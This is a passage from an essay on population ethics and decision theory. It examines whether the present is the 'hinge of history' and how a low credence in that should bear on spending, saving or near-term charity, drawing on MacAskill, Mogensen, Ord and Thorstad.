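# How a low credence in living at a pivotal time should affect what we do now

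## What a pivotal time is, and which decisions depend on it

A pivotal time is a period in which people can influence the long-run future far more than they can in most other periods. Some philosophers believe that the present is such a period, and a few believe that no other period, past or future, matches it. Their usual phrase for this comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in *On What Matters* (2011), "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit was thinking of how fast science and technology had changed over the last two centuries, and he expected that people would soon have the power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he added that if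 there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, only we can start a civilisation that fills a galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and we could also prevent it from ever starting.

Parfit gave almost no argument for any of this, apart from a brief remark in the talk that a species living on several planets would be in less danger. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy, the philosopher MacAskill (2020) tried to state the claim precisely enough to assess it, and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true.

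### Influence

MacAskill defines the influence of a time (he writes "influentialness") as the expected good that one can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A person's credence in a claim is the probability she assigns to it. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) works through the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it means a loss of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home means a loss of 50 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. For someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 0 = 15, compared with a certain loss of 5 for carrying it. She should therefore carry it, even though she thinks rain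 is less likely than not. She should leave it at home only if her credence in rain drops below 10%.

Now suppose that 30% was her prior, the credence she had before she looked out of the window. She sees dark clouds, which are three times as likely on a day when rain is coming as on a day that stays dry. That ratio, 3, is the Bayes factor of the clouds. To find her new credence, she turns the prior into odds (3:7), multiplies by the Bayes factor (9:7) and turns the result back into a probability, about 56%. In a desert, where her prior might be 1%, the same clouds would raise the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, and she could leave the umbrella at home. But if a soaking would ruin something worth 500, she should carry the umbrella even in the desert.

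The same reasoning applies to the hinge of history. In his 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which he later turned into the chapter, MacAskill supposed that people at the hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that people at other times would have about a 1 in 100 chance of seeing such signs. The signs then have a Bayes factor of 100. Whether that makes it believable that we are at the hinge depends on the prior. If our credence is still small, whether it should change what we do depends on the stakes.

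Influence, in MacAskill's sense, depends on how much is open at a time and how well the people living then can act on it. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole future of the human race but was in no position to know it. The hunter-gatherer had little influence, because he could not have turned resources into large amounts of expected good. Similarly, a great deal might be open this century, but we might understand the world, or morality, so poorly that our successors would use resources better even at a time when less is open. In a simple example from MacAskill, you have a 60% chance of spending a sum well and someone later would have an 80% chance. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth nothing, you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of value to get the sum to the later person.

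On this definition, a person's influence depends on what they could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics had enormous influence, even if they never tried. Influence is also measured per person, so a more eventful period isn't necessarily a more influential one. The twentieth century may have mattered more overall than the seventeenth, but about five times as many people lived in it, so one person with a given sum might have done more good in the seventeenth. Influence can also vary between people alive at the same time. As MacAskill says, a farmer in the Central African Republic gains nothing from learning that the present is full of opportunities that only others can reach.

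MacAskill says that the probabilities used to work out expected good are our own. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to the chapter, finds this hard to reconcile with MacAskill's argument that people in the past, such as educated Europeans in 1600, had less influence than we do largely because they knew so much less about the world. If we judge by what we know, their ignorance need not have limited how much good they *could* have done in expectation, and may only have kept them from noticing that they could do it. Mogensen suggests a fix, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. We suppose that someone in the past had tried to do the most good, use his own empirical and moral beliefs to work out what he would have chosen, and then use ours to work out how much good that choice would have done in expectation. This seems to be what MacAskill needs, and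 it implies that a time can lack influence simply because the people in it would aim at the wrong things.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussions of the hinge of history slide between claims of quite different strength:

- The present is the most influential time ever, or among the very few most influential. This is the hinge of history hypothesis.
- The present is a very influential time, though there may be many others like it, or better.
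- The risk of human extinction is high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. This is the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

One can accept that we live in a time of perils and deny that we live at the hinge, because the first claim is about danger and the second is about influence. MacAskill observes that if extinction risk were high and nobody could lower it, that fact would be of historical interest only. The risk could also peak in two hundred years, before it falls, in which case the people alive then may have more influence than we do.

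Another reason to think the present is pivotal is what MacAskill calls the value lock-in view, on which some technology will soon let the people or agents who control it fix their values in place for the rest of history. His main example is the view, which he attributes to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that artificial intelligence will far surpass human intelligence and that the outcome of that transition will determine everything afterwards. If the technology is near, the present matters because it affects who or what ends up in control, and extinction is only one of the possible bad outcomes.

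MacAskill argues against weakening the hinge of history hypothesis to the claim that the present is merely a very influential time, as most readers who find the hypothesis too strong will want to do. He argues that the Bostrom-Yudkowsky picture has a single decisive moment, so anyone who cannot believe that we live at that moment has to give up the picture as well. He adds that if some later time has even more influence than ours, sending resources to that time becomes an obvious plan. In *Summary*, a short account of the chapter, Harris adds that the more modest versions need weaker evidence but that there is also less evidence for them.

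The word "ever" matters less than it seems to. As Mogensen points out, nobody can send money to the past, so earlier people matter to the choice between spending and saving only as evidence about how influence changes over time. The forum essay *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* accordingly states the hypothesis roughly as the claim that no future time will offer a higher impact than now. MacAskill accepts this point for decisions about what to do, and considers a version that compares us only with people over the next thousand years, since we may be unable to pass resources on for much longer than that. He thinks this version is much more plausible at the outset, though still unlikely.

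### Near-term help, direct work or saving

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its entry *Hinge of history* lists two choices that may depend on the hypothesis: which causes to prioritize, and whether to give or invest. Both involve direct work, which means spending resources now to change the long-run future, for example by lowering extinction risk. The first choice is between direct work and helping people in the near term, for example by treating disease. The second is between direct work and saving so that people can do more later, which includes investing money and building up a movement or a body of knowledge.

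The choice between direct work and near-term help depends on how much good direct work does now, in absolute terms. The influence of other centuries is irrelevant to that choice. The choice between direct work and saving depends on how our influence compares with that of the people who would eventually spend the money. Some invented figures show how much the answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose a given sum does 1 unit of good if it goes to near-term help.

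| Situation | Near-term help | Direct work now | Saving, with returns | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work is good now, saved money does more | 1 | 10 | 50 | Saving |
| Direct work is good now, saved money does less | 1 | 10 | 2 | Direct work |
| Direct work is poor now, saved money does less | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Near-term help |
| Direct work is poor now, saved money does more | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | Saving |

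In the row where near-term help wins, direct work does more good now than the same money would do later, so if all later times are alike, no future time has more influence than the present. Spending on direct work is still a mistake, because even now it does less good than near-term help. In the top row, direct work does ten times as much good as near-term help, but saving beats both. Saving can win even if influence is going to decline. If savings grow tenfold and each unit then does half as much good as it does today, they produce 50, compared with 10 from direct work now. Being at the hinge is therefore not enough to justify spending on direct work now. The present's lead in influence also has to exceed the returns to saving, which is why MacAskill says that the case for acting right away depends on our own lifetimes being *far* more influential than the times after we die.

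The 10 in the table may also be an average. If there is a 1% chance that the sum would do 1,000 units of good through direct work and a 99% chance that it would do nothing, its expected good is 10. So a low credence that direct work can do much good now doesn't by itself mean that its expected value is low. MacAskill makes much the same point in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Someone might give the hinge of history hypothesis a credence of only 0.1% and still reasonably think that work on extinction risk has a higher expected value than short-run help, given what is at stake. He also allows that a person could be certain that the hypothesis is false, see no direct work worth doing today, and still put the long-run future first, by saving for people who will have better opportunities. Scepticism about the hypothesis may therefore favour saving rather than a return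 to near-term help.

The comparison with saving works the same way when later opportunities are uncertain. Suppose your best option now is worth 1, and a future person's best option is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The expected value of passing the money on is 1.25, and MacAskill says you should pass it on. If the chance of the better option were only 10%, the expected value would fall to 0.65, so you should spend the money yourself.

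All this assumes that we can tell direct work from investment, and Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has explained how. MacAskill counts time spent on increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Yet his examples of direct work that might have had real influence in 1600 include shaping the values of the time, for instance through religious institutions. It is unclear why recruiting altruists should count as investment if changing a society's values counts as direct work. The obvious definition of investment, using resources for the sake of a distant payoff, would cover all work on the long-run future, so anyone who cares mainly about that future would have no choice to make between investment and direct work.

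Mogensen also points out that saying one time has more influence than another can mean two things. It can mean that direct spending does more good at that time, or that it beats investing by a wider margin. Only the margin matters for deciding whether to spend or save. If the good people can do by investing has always risen exactly in step with the good they can do by direct spending, a long upward trend in influence in the first sense gives no reason to save.

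The difficulty of drawing a line between spending and saving seems to me less serious for a particular decision than for a general theory. A foundation choosing between a vaccine programme and an endowment knows that the endowment is the saving. Paying to train young researchers is much harder to classify, and a good share of actual funding for the long-run future is similar.

### The vast future inside the hypothesis

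MacAskill's official statement of the hinge of history hypothesis is that we are among the very most influential people ever (in the top million, say) out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Mogensen objects that including a vast future in the hypothesis reverses Parfit's idea. If an astronomical number of people will live, humanity does not die out soon, so someone who *knew* the hypothesis to be true in this form would see no urgency in preventing extinction this century. For Parfit, the present is distinctive because our survival is in doubt, which is also why preventing extinction is especially urgent.

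Mogensen suggests replacing the actual number of future people in the hypothesis with the expected number. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out this century, and that there will be a quadrillion future people if it survives, expects 500 trillion. She can accept the amended hypothesis and still worry about extinction. Mogensen argues that the amendment also undoes MacAskill's reasoning about the prior, which concerns how low the credence should be.

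The original wording works well enough for testing Parfit's view. MacAskill explained in a March 2020 note on his post that he focused on the joint claim, a vast future and a uniquely influential present, because the views he wanted to test imply that it has a significant probability. If you are 50% confident that this century is decisive, and you give us a 50% chance of surviving it if it is, then your credence in the joint claim should be about 25%. If good arguments put the joint claim at one in a million, you cannot keep both of your other numbers. But the wording is misleading as a guide to action, because it leaves out every case in which people now had the chance to secure a vast future and failed, and those are the cases that people working on extinction risk are trying to prevent.

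### Whether we need the hinge at all

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, suspect that better wording will not help. They assess six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists, and propose a seventh in terms of decision theory. They judge each definition by whether it centres on human agency, whether it is relevant to decisions, and what it implies about resources. None of the seven fully meets all three criteria. They conclude that the hinge metaphor is powerful rhetoric, but that attempts to make it precise either give no guidance for action or remain vague. They still think that current existential risks call for urgent attention, and that strong action can be justified without showing that the present is the unique or most critical moment in history. They think it is more productive to look at specific risks and decisions.

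This is largely right for the choice between direct work and near-term help. A fund considering a programme against engineered pathogens can ask what it costs, how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and how much good the same money would do in a hospital, without needing to rank centuries by how pivotal they are.

The fund still faces the old questions when it tries to fill in the numbers, though. How much good it does to prevent extinction this century depends on what happens afterwards. If the risk stays just as high in every later century, humanity will probably not last long anyway, and the programme will have achieved much less than it seemed to. The cost-benefit estimate therefore depends on the time of perils hypothesis. Timing matters too, since money the fund spends on pathogens this decade is not there for whatever turns up in the next, so the fund needs a view about how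 present opportunities compare with later ones. Roussos and colleagues remove the need to claim that this is the most influential time in history, which is a real gain because neither decision ever required that claim. But if the fund reports that a million dollars buys a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction, it is still implicitly making a claim about the influence of the present, and a sceptic can ask how many other generations could have bought as much.

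## How low the credence should be

MacAskill argues that, before we look at any evidence about our own time, we should think it extremely unlikely that we are the most influential people. He also thinks the evidence is too weak to overcome such a low starting probability. His argument relies on a rule for reasoning when you don't know where in history you are.

### Where we should expect to find ourselves

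Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a randomly chosen observer in each possible world. Mogensen illustrates this with a party. If the host admires 4 of the 20 guests, and you are a guest who knows nothing more, you should be 20% confident that you are one of the four. Your credence that the host admires you *most* should be 5%, because only one of the 20 guests can be admired most. In general, if n people exist, your prior for having the most of anything is 1/n.

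Under a companion rule, the self-indication assumption, worlds with more observers like you deserve proportionally more credence.

The two rules have opposite effects in the doomsday argument, the argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose you think the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. By self-sampling, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the total is small and 1 in 2,000 if it is large. Finding yourself that early therefore favours the small total by a Bayes factor of 1,000, and your credence in the large one drops from 50% to about 0.1%. If you also accept self-indication, you start out 1,000 times as confident in the large total as in the small one, because it contains 1,000 times as many people. The two factors cancel, and your credence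 in the large total returns to 50%.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* uses self-indication in this way to block the doomsday argument. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković rejects the arguments for self-indication and concludes that escaping the doomsday argument requires another route. A well-known worry about self-indication is that it leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is supremely confident that the world is large simply because he exists.

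MacAskill accepts both self-sampling and self-indication, but his argument about the hinge of history needs only self-sampling. Self-sampling gives our chance of being among the most influential people, given how many people will ever live. Self-indication affects only how likely each total is.

### From the prior to one in a thousand

If civilisation lasts for n centuries, one of them is the most influential, so the prior that it is this one should be 1/n. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill roughly estimated this prior. He assumed civilisation could last at most a trillion years, until about when the last stars will form, and gave it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That chance alone contributes a million centuries to civilisation's expected length, so he set the prior at 1 in 1 million. Because later centuries have fewer people still to come, he also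 spread the probability over only the first tenth of the period, which gives 1 in 100,000.

MacAskill puts the chance of seeing signs of the hinge at other times at 1 in 100. He gets this figure by supposing that people in just one century of the past 10,000 years would have had seemingly strong evidence that they were living at the hinge. He thinks this is conservative, since the beginnings of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked like the hinge at the time. In the chapter he quotes Li Si, a Qin dynasty philosopher, who told his ruler "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages" when urging him to crush the feudal lords at once.

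The resulting Bayes factor of 100 raises the prior odds from 1:99,999 to 100:99,999, so the credence rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

Reaching 10% from the same prior would take a Bayes factor of roughly 10,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, under assumptions MacAskill considers reasonable. The case for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and he doesn't see how they could be thousands of times stronger as evidence than such a trial. His credence in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

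MacAskill adds that the hypothesis is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet if you see the cards in a jumbled order, you should believe that is their order. If they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that explains the order much better. In the same way, if a chain of reasoning leads us to conclude that we have more influence than almost anyone who will ever live, a mistake in the reasoning is a better explanation than the conclusion being true. He lists some likely sources of error. Present events are more vivid to us than future ones. People who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to believe that the risk is high. And people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles.

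This suspicion shouldn't lower the credence twice, though, because the 1% chance of seeing signs when we aren't at the hinge already covers every way of being misled, including our own bad reasoning. Instead, the suspicion limits how much we can learn from finding an argument convincing. If people who are not at the hinge become convinced that they are 1% of the time, then our being convinced has a Bayes factor of at most 100, however good the argument looks. That limit doesn't apply to plain observations that people in most other centuries could not have made.

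### The chance that this century is the last

It is a mistake to infer a prior of 1 in 1 million from an expected million centuries. MacAskill wrote in March 2020 that he had stated the prior wrongly, and had meant only that *if* civilisation lasts n centuries, the prior is 1/n. Mogensen shows that when we don't know n, self-sampling requires us to average 1/n over all possible values of n, and the result can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of n. He notes that William Kiely raised similar points online.

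Suppose civilisation is equally likely to last 10 more centuries or a million. The average of N, the number of centuries left, is about 500,000, almost all of it from the long future, and 1 divided by that is 0.0002%. The average of 1/N is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000,000, or about 5%, almost all of it from the short future.

A less artificial case is one in which every century has the same chance p of being the last. The average of 1/N is then p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p). If p is 0.1%, civilisation's expected lifespan is 1,000 centuries, but the prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining is about 0.7%.

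The prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining also can't be lower than our credence that it is the last, because if it is the last, no later century can have more influence. Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The prior that this generation is the most influential of those remaining is then at least 10%, and the prior that you are among the million most influential people now living or still to come is at least 10% of 1 million in 7.7 billion, or about 1 in 77,000. The corresponding prior in MacAskill's chapter, which assumes a trillion trillion future people, is one in a million trillion, thirteen orders of magnitude lower.

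This argument uses self-sampling alone, but it also works for someone who accepts self-indication, as long as early people are neither more nor less likely than late ones to have the most influence. Self-indication weights each possible future by its population, which exactly cancels the 1/N and makes the prior 1 divided by the average of N. That prior is right only for someone who has no idea where in history they are. We know that about 100 billion people came before us. As in the doomsday example, taking that into account removes the extra weight on large populations, so the prior is again the average of 1/N.

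MacAskill can reply that the chance of early extinction doesn't make his joint claim, which includes a vast future, any likelier. A commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* made the related point that the higher prior comes almost entirely from short futures, in which there isn't much to influence. If a comet is going to kill us whatever we do, learning that no later century will have more influence doesn't help us. This objection doesn't apply to extinctions that people could have prevented. So the floor rules out a tiny prior for the comparison between the present and later times, but it doesn't show that we can do anything useful.

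The philosopher Toby Ord raised a related objection in the same comments. He argued that MacAskill's way of setting priors would show that extinction or permanent lock-in in the coming century is almost impossible. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and the risk is the same in every century. The risk per century then has to be about one in a billion. It would be strange to be that confident about the coming century because of a guess about the next trillion years. We know more about the present risk than about how long civilisation will last, so we should mostly use the first to estimate the second.

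### Priors over events

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) this century at about one in six. He disagrees with MacAskill mainly about the prior. He thinks it should be lower for later centuries, because the events that would make a century pivotal, such as extinction or a lock-in of values, can prevent later centuries from being pivotal.

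He models this with Laplace's law of succession. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a slightly different starting distribution, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives about 1 in 4,000.

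He then argues that we should count people instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. If we measure history by the number of lives, the coming century is equivalent to about a twentieth of it, so the prior rises to 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys version.

Counting people also answers a popular form of the sceptical argument. The essayist Freddie deBoer appeals to a "temporal Copernican principle", which says that because a lifetime is a tiny part of the human past, we should distrust anyone who claims the great turning point falls within ours. But recent centuries have been more crowded, so a person picked at random from everyone who has lived is far more likely to come from one of them than a year picked at random is. This reply works only against comparisons with the past. If trillions of people are still to come, counting people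 makes us look less typical, and the principle amounts to MacAskill's argument again.

The table shows how much the credence depends on the prior. It applies two Bayes factors, 3 and 100. The first is about that of MacAskill's trial, and the second is a figure he gives.

| Prior | How it arises | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Among the million most influential of 100 trillion people | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 1 million |
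| 1 in 100,000 | Spread evenly over 100,000 centuries | 1 in 33,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Law of succession, counting centuries | 0.15% | 5% |
| 5% | Law of succession, counting people | 14% | 84% |

Ord does not claim anything like 84%. He says only that the evidence could easily raise his prior above 10%.

MacAskill has several objections to Ord's rule. If the first person ever to live applied it, she would give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if she knew that billions were coming. The rule also depends heavily on where we start counting, since starting with *Homo sapiens*, farming or industry would give different values of n. And its probabilities can sum to less than 1. If there will be exactly three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the law of succession gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which sum to 3/4.

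Ord replies that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives in general when the total population is known, but would use it where one event rules out later ones. That answers the strongest-person example, but it also confirms MacAskill's point that the two are assigning priors to different claims. Ord's 5% is the probability of a decisive event. For the century to be influential in MacAskill's sense, people must also be able to change how the event turns out.

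A harder problem for Ord is that his rule implies the event should probably have happened already. By the law of succession, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without it is 1 in 2,001. Ord admits that this counts against the prior but doesn't think it rules the prior out. The same problem weakens his suggestion that anyone unsure which prior to use should mix them, which would give a substantial credence. Suppose you give his rule a weight of 10%, give the other 90% to views on which nothing decisive was due by now, and count in blocks of people the size of today's population. About twenty blocks have gone by, and on Ord's rule the chance that all of them would be uneventful was 1 in 21. The rule's weight therefore falls to about 0.5%, and it adds only about 0.02% to the prior. When a commenter raised this kind of updating, Ord agreed that it would reduce or remove the effect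 of mixing. Even so, 0.02% is about twenty times the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill started with, and a Bayes factor of 100 would raise it to about 2%.

### The surprise of being early

Much of the improbability that MacAskill finds in our living at the hinge of history may come from the improbability of our living so early. According to *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, Shlegeris argued in 2020 that if the future is large, it is surprising that we live so early in it. Given that we are early, it is not very surprising that we live at a pivotal time.

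On MacAskill's numbers, if a trillion trillion people are to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Anyone who believes in a vast future already accepts that we are this early, despite those odds. Now suppose that the most influential people live somewhere in that early group. If about a twentieth of the group is alive now, being in the most influential generation is about a twentieth as likely as being in the group at all.

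One commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* argued that our apparent earliness itself needs an explanation, and suggested that the future might be short, that we might be in a simulation, or that early people might not have much influence. But MacAskill can't easily make this objection, because he accepts self-indication. As in the doomsday example, self-indication removes the reason to treat our early position as evidence against a large future. It leaves open whether early people have unusual influence, which depends on facts about the world.

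Olle Häggström's 2025 chapter, *The Hinge of History and the Choice between Patient and Urgent Longtermism*, gives a related argument. As *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* summarises it, events as momentous as first venturing into space or first developing advanced AI probably happen near the hinge of history. We live close to those events, as very few people in a long history do. This is strong evidence that we live near the hinge, perhaps enough to offset most of the tiny prior. Häggström adds that nobody should be confident that we have even the basics of this kind of reasoning right, which limits how much any argument from base rates can show.

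Suppose there will be a million centuries, and there is a 10% chance that the most influential one is the century of the first spaceflight. The prior that ours is the most influential is 1 in 1 million. If ours is the most influential, the chance that it contains the first spaceflight is 10%. If it isn't, the chance is a little under 1 in 1 million. Observing that the first spaceflight happened in our century therefore gives a Bayes factor of over 100,000 and a posterior of 10%. With a billion centuries, the posterior would still be 10%, because the length of history cancels out.

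This seems to be the best answer to MacAskill's claim that the evidence can't be strong enough. The evidence is an observation about which century we live in, and people in 1520 who wrongly thought they lived at the hinge of history could not have made it. But the argument assumes the 10% it ends with. Someone could assume the same for the century of the first farms, the first printed books or the first interstellar settlement. The probabilities for all these centuries can't add up to more than 100%, so the real disagreement is over how to divide the 100% among centuries.

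Holden Karnofsky, whom MacAskill credits as an influence, made a similar argument in a 2021 essay, *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* He argues that people who think this could be the most important century don't have to prove from scratch that we live in a strange time, because the speed of growth and our early place in any long future already show that we do.

MacAskill accepts much of this. He calls rapid growth the strongest argument for the hinge of history hypothesis. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce about 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like ours can't last long. Rapid progress also means we reach any decisive technologies sooner. He thinks living on a single planet matters too, because civilisation is small, everyone can communicate almost instantly, and one disaster could reach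 everybody. But he points out that a second planet would give little protection against the risks specialists fear most, such as a hostile superintelligence, and that we may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years.

His main reply is that all this supports only the much weaker claim that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, and gives no reason to single out *our* lifetimes. If there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls in a period of fast growth, and that period could last up to 10,000 years, spreading the chance evenly gives each century 0.1%. If you are 50% confident that it falls in the next 5,000 years, each century gets 1%. To go much higher, you need a reason to favour this century over the next few dozen. A forecast that a particular dangerous technology will arrive within decades would be such a reason, but general facts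 about growth and earliness are not. So once we have taken our unusual position into account, people's views about specific risks matter more than the choice of prior.

### Whether influence keeps rising

MacAskill also gives an argument that doesn't depend on priors. People's influence has grown over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we could pass resources to will probably have more influence than we do.

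MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice came from piles of straw, and saw slavery as part of the natural order. Such a person could have done little for the long-run future and might well have done harm. He thinks a comparison with 1970, though closer, supports the same conclusion. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and the ethics of how many people there should be became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. We should expect to be missing equally important discoveries. His examples of where they might lie are how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value and how well civilisation would recover from a collapse.

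Mogensen finds the supposed trend surprising, because earlier people could affect everything that we can affect, and us as well. He thinks MacAskill can avoid this problem only by counting their effects on later people's goals and abilities as investment, so the trend depends on where we draw the unclear line between investment and direct work. If helping to found a scientific society in the seventeenth century was direct work, the people who did it may have had more influence than anyone alive today. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly argued that starting a field does far more good per person than enlarging it by 1% later, so the good that one more person can do can shrink as the field gets crowded, even while knowledge grows.

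Mogensen also points out that the argument requires us to be more influential than everyone before us. At least 100 billion people have lived, so under the self-sampling assumption, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill still believes that we are, based on the same kind of informal evidence that he considers too weak to show that we live at the hinge of history.

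The trend also rests on very few data points. As *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* observes, there is little reason to think people had more influence in 700 CE than in 600 CE, so there are only a handful of broad eras to extrapolate from. Part of the recent rise in influence also comes from new dangers that people could reduce. That part can't continue indefinitely, because civilisation won't last long if the dangers keep growing.

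Still, the argument about knowledge has some force over the next few decades. Anyone who is unsure which risks matter most, or what would reduce them, should expect people in 2060 to know more. That makes it less likely that today is the most pivotal time, but we can't infer from this whether that time is thirty or three thousand years away.

### The credences people defend

MacAskill's range of 0.1% to 1% is the lowest that anyone in this exchange explicitly defends after taking the evidence into account. One commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* averaged over several simple patterns that influence might follow and got about 2% for the next ten centuries combined, or 0.2% for each. Ord thinks the evidence can easily take the figure above 10%. In 2019, MacAskill had the impression that many of the longtermists he knew (people who judge actions mainly by their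 effects on the very long-run future) would say more than 30%.

These figures don't all estimate the same thing. Ord starts from the chance of a decisive event, while MacAskill's figure is for the most influential century ever, a stricter claim than the choice between spending and saving requires. But the credences range from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3, so even the sceptics who have put a number on their view are far above one in a million trillion.

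## Whether large stakes make a small credence decisive

MacAskill concedes that even a 0.1% credence in the hinge of history hypothesis could make direct work better than near-term help. He also notes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that if extinction risk is high now and stays high indefinitely, the future isn't large in expectation, so less is at stake and the argument fails.

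Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give a numerical version of this kind of argument in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with 10 billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so that chance alone adds 100 trillion to the expected number of future people. In one of their examples, £1 billion of grants lowers the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 0.001%. This would save a billion lives in expectation, or 10,000 lives per £10,000. By the estimate the paper uses, the best near-term charities save about 4 lives per £10,000.

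On these figures, direct work does 2,500 times as much good as near-term help, even for someone who is 99.9% sure that humanity won't last the billion years. If the grants work as supposed, near-term help does more good only if the chance of the billion-year future is below about 1 in 2.5 million. But the grants may be less effective. If they reduced risk by only a thousandth as much as supposed, direct work would do only 2.5 times as much good as near-term help.

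The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell defends the general principle that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation (blog post quoted in Thorstad 2025, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*). As with the earlier 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, the unlikely case can supply nearly all the expected value, so the expected stakes may still be high even if you are very confident that little is at stake. Chappell allows one exception, which is that the act might also have a chance of doing comparable harm, and this could cancel the benefit.

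### What it is worth to survive a century

The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees with Chappell about direct work, and he bases his case on a model of extinction risk. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) begins with a simple version of the model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that people survive has value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value.

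If people survive this century, they get v for this century, an expected (1 − r)v for the next, (1 − r)²v for the one after that, and so on. The total is v/r, which is 5v if r is 20%. Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't change later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

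A project that cuts this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. A higher risk gives the project more to cut, but it also means that the people it saves will probably die out soon afterwards. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century. If the project instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high, so a cut from 20% to 19% is worth less than a cut from 2% to 1%.

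In Greaves and colleagues' example, this model with a constant risk of 20% per century makes surviving this century worth 50 billion lives (five centuries of 10 billion people) instead of 100 trillion. The £1 billion of grants then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or 5 for every £10,000, which is about what the near-term charities achieve.

Thorstad shows that more generous assumptions add little to the value of reducing risk while the risk stays at 20% per century. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth only 4.5 times the value of this century. With a constant risk of 0.2%, the same cut would be worth almost 50,000 times the value of this century. Thorstad also finds that a project that lowers the risk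 by 10% in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of the value of this century, if every century has the same value and the risk starts at 20%.

The stakes become large if the risk falls after this century. Suppose the risk is r this century and a much lower q in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v + (1 − q)v + (1 − q)²v + …, which equals v/q. The same project gains f × r × v/q.

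Let r be 20%, q one in a million and f 1%. If the risk stays constant, the project is worth 0.01v. If the risk falls, it is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 × v, or 2,000v. Someone with a credence of 1 in 1,000 that the risk will fall, and the rest in constant risk, should value the project at about 2.01v, roughly 200 times its value if constant risk were certain. The two cases contribute equally when the credence in falling risk is about 5 in a million. This threshold is roughly q/r, so the further the risk would fall, the smaller the credence at which that possibility matters.

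Thorstad's own formula covers a dangerous period of any length. If the risk stays at r for N centuries before it falls, the project is worth

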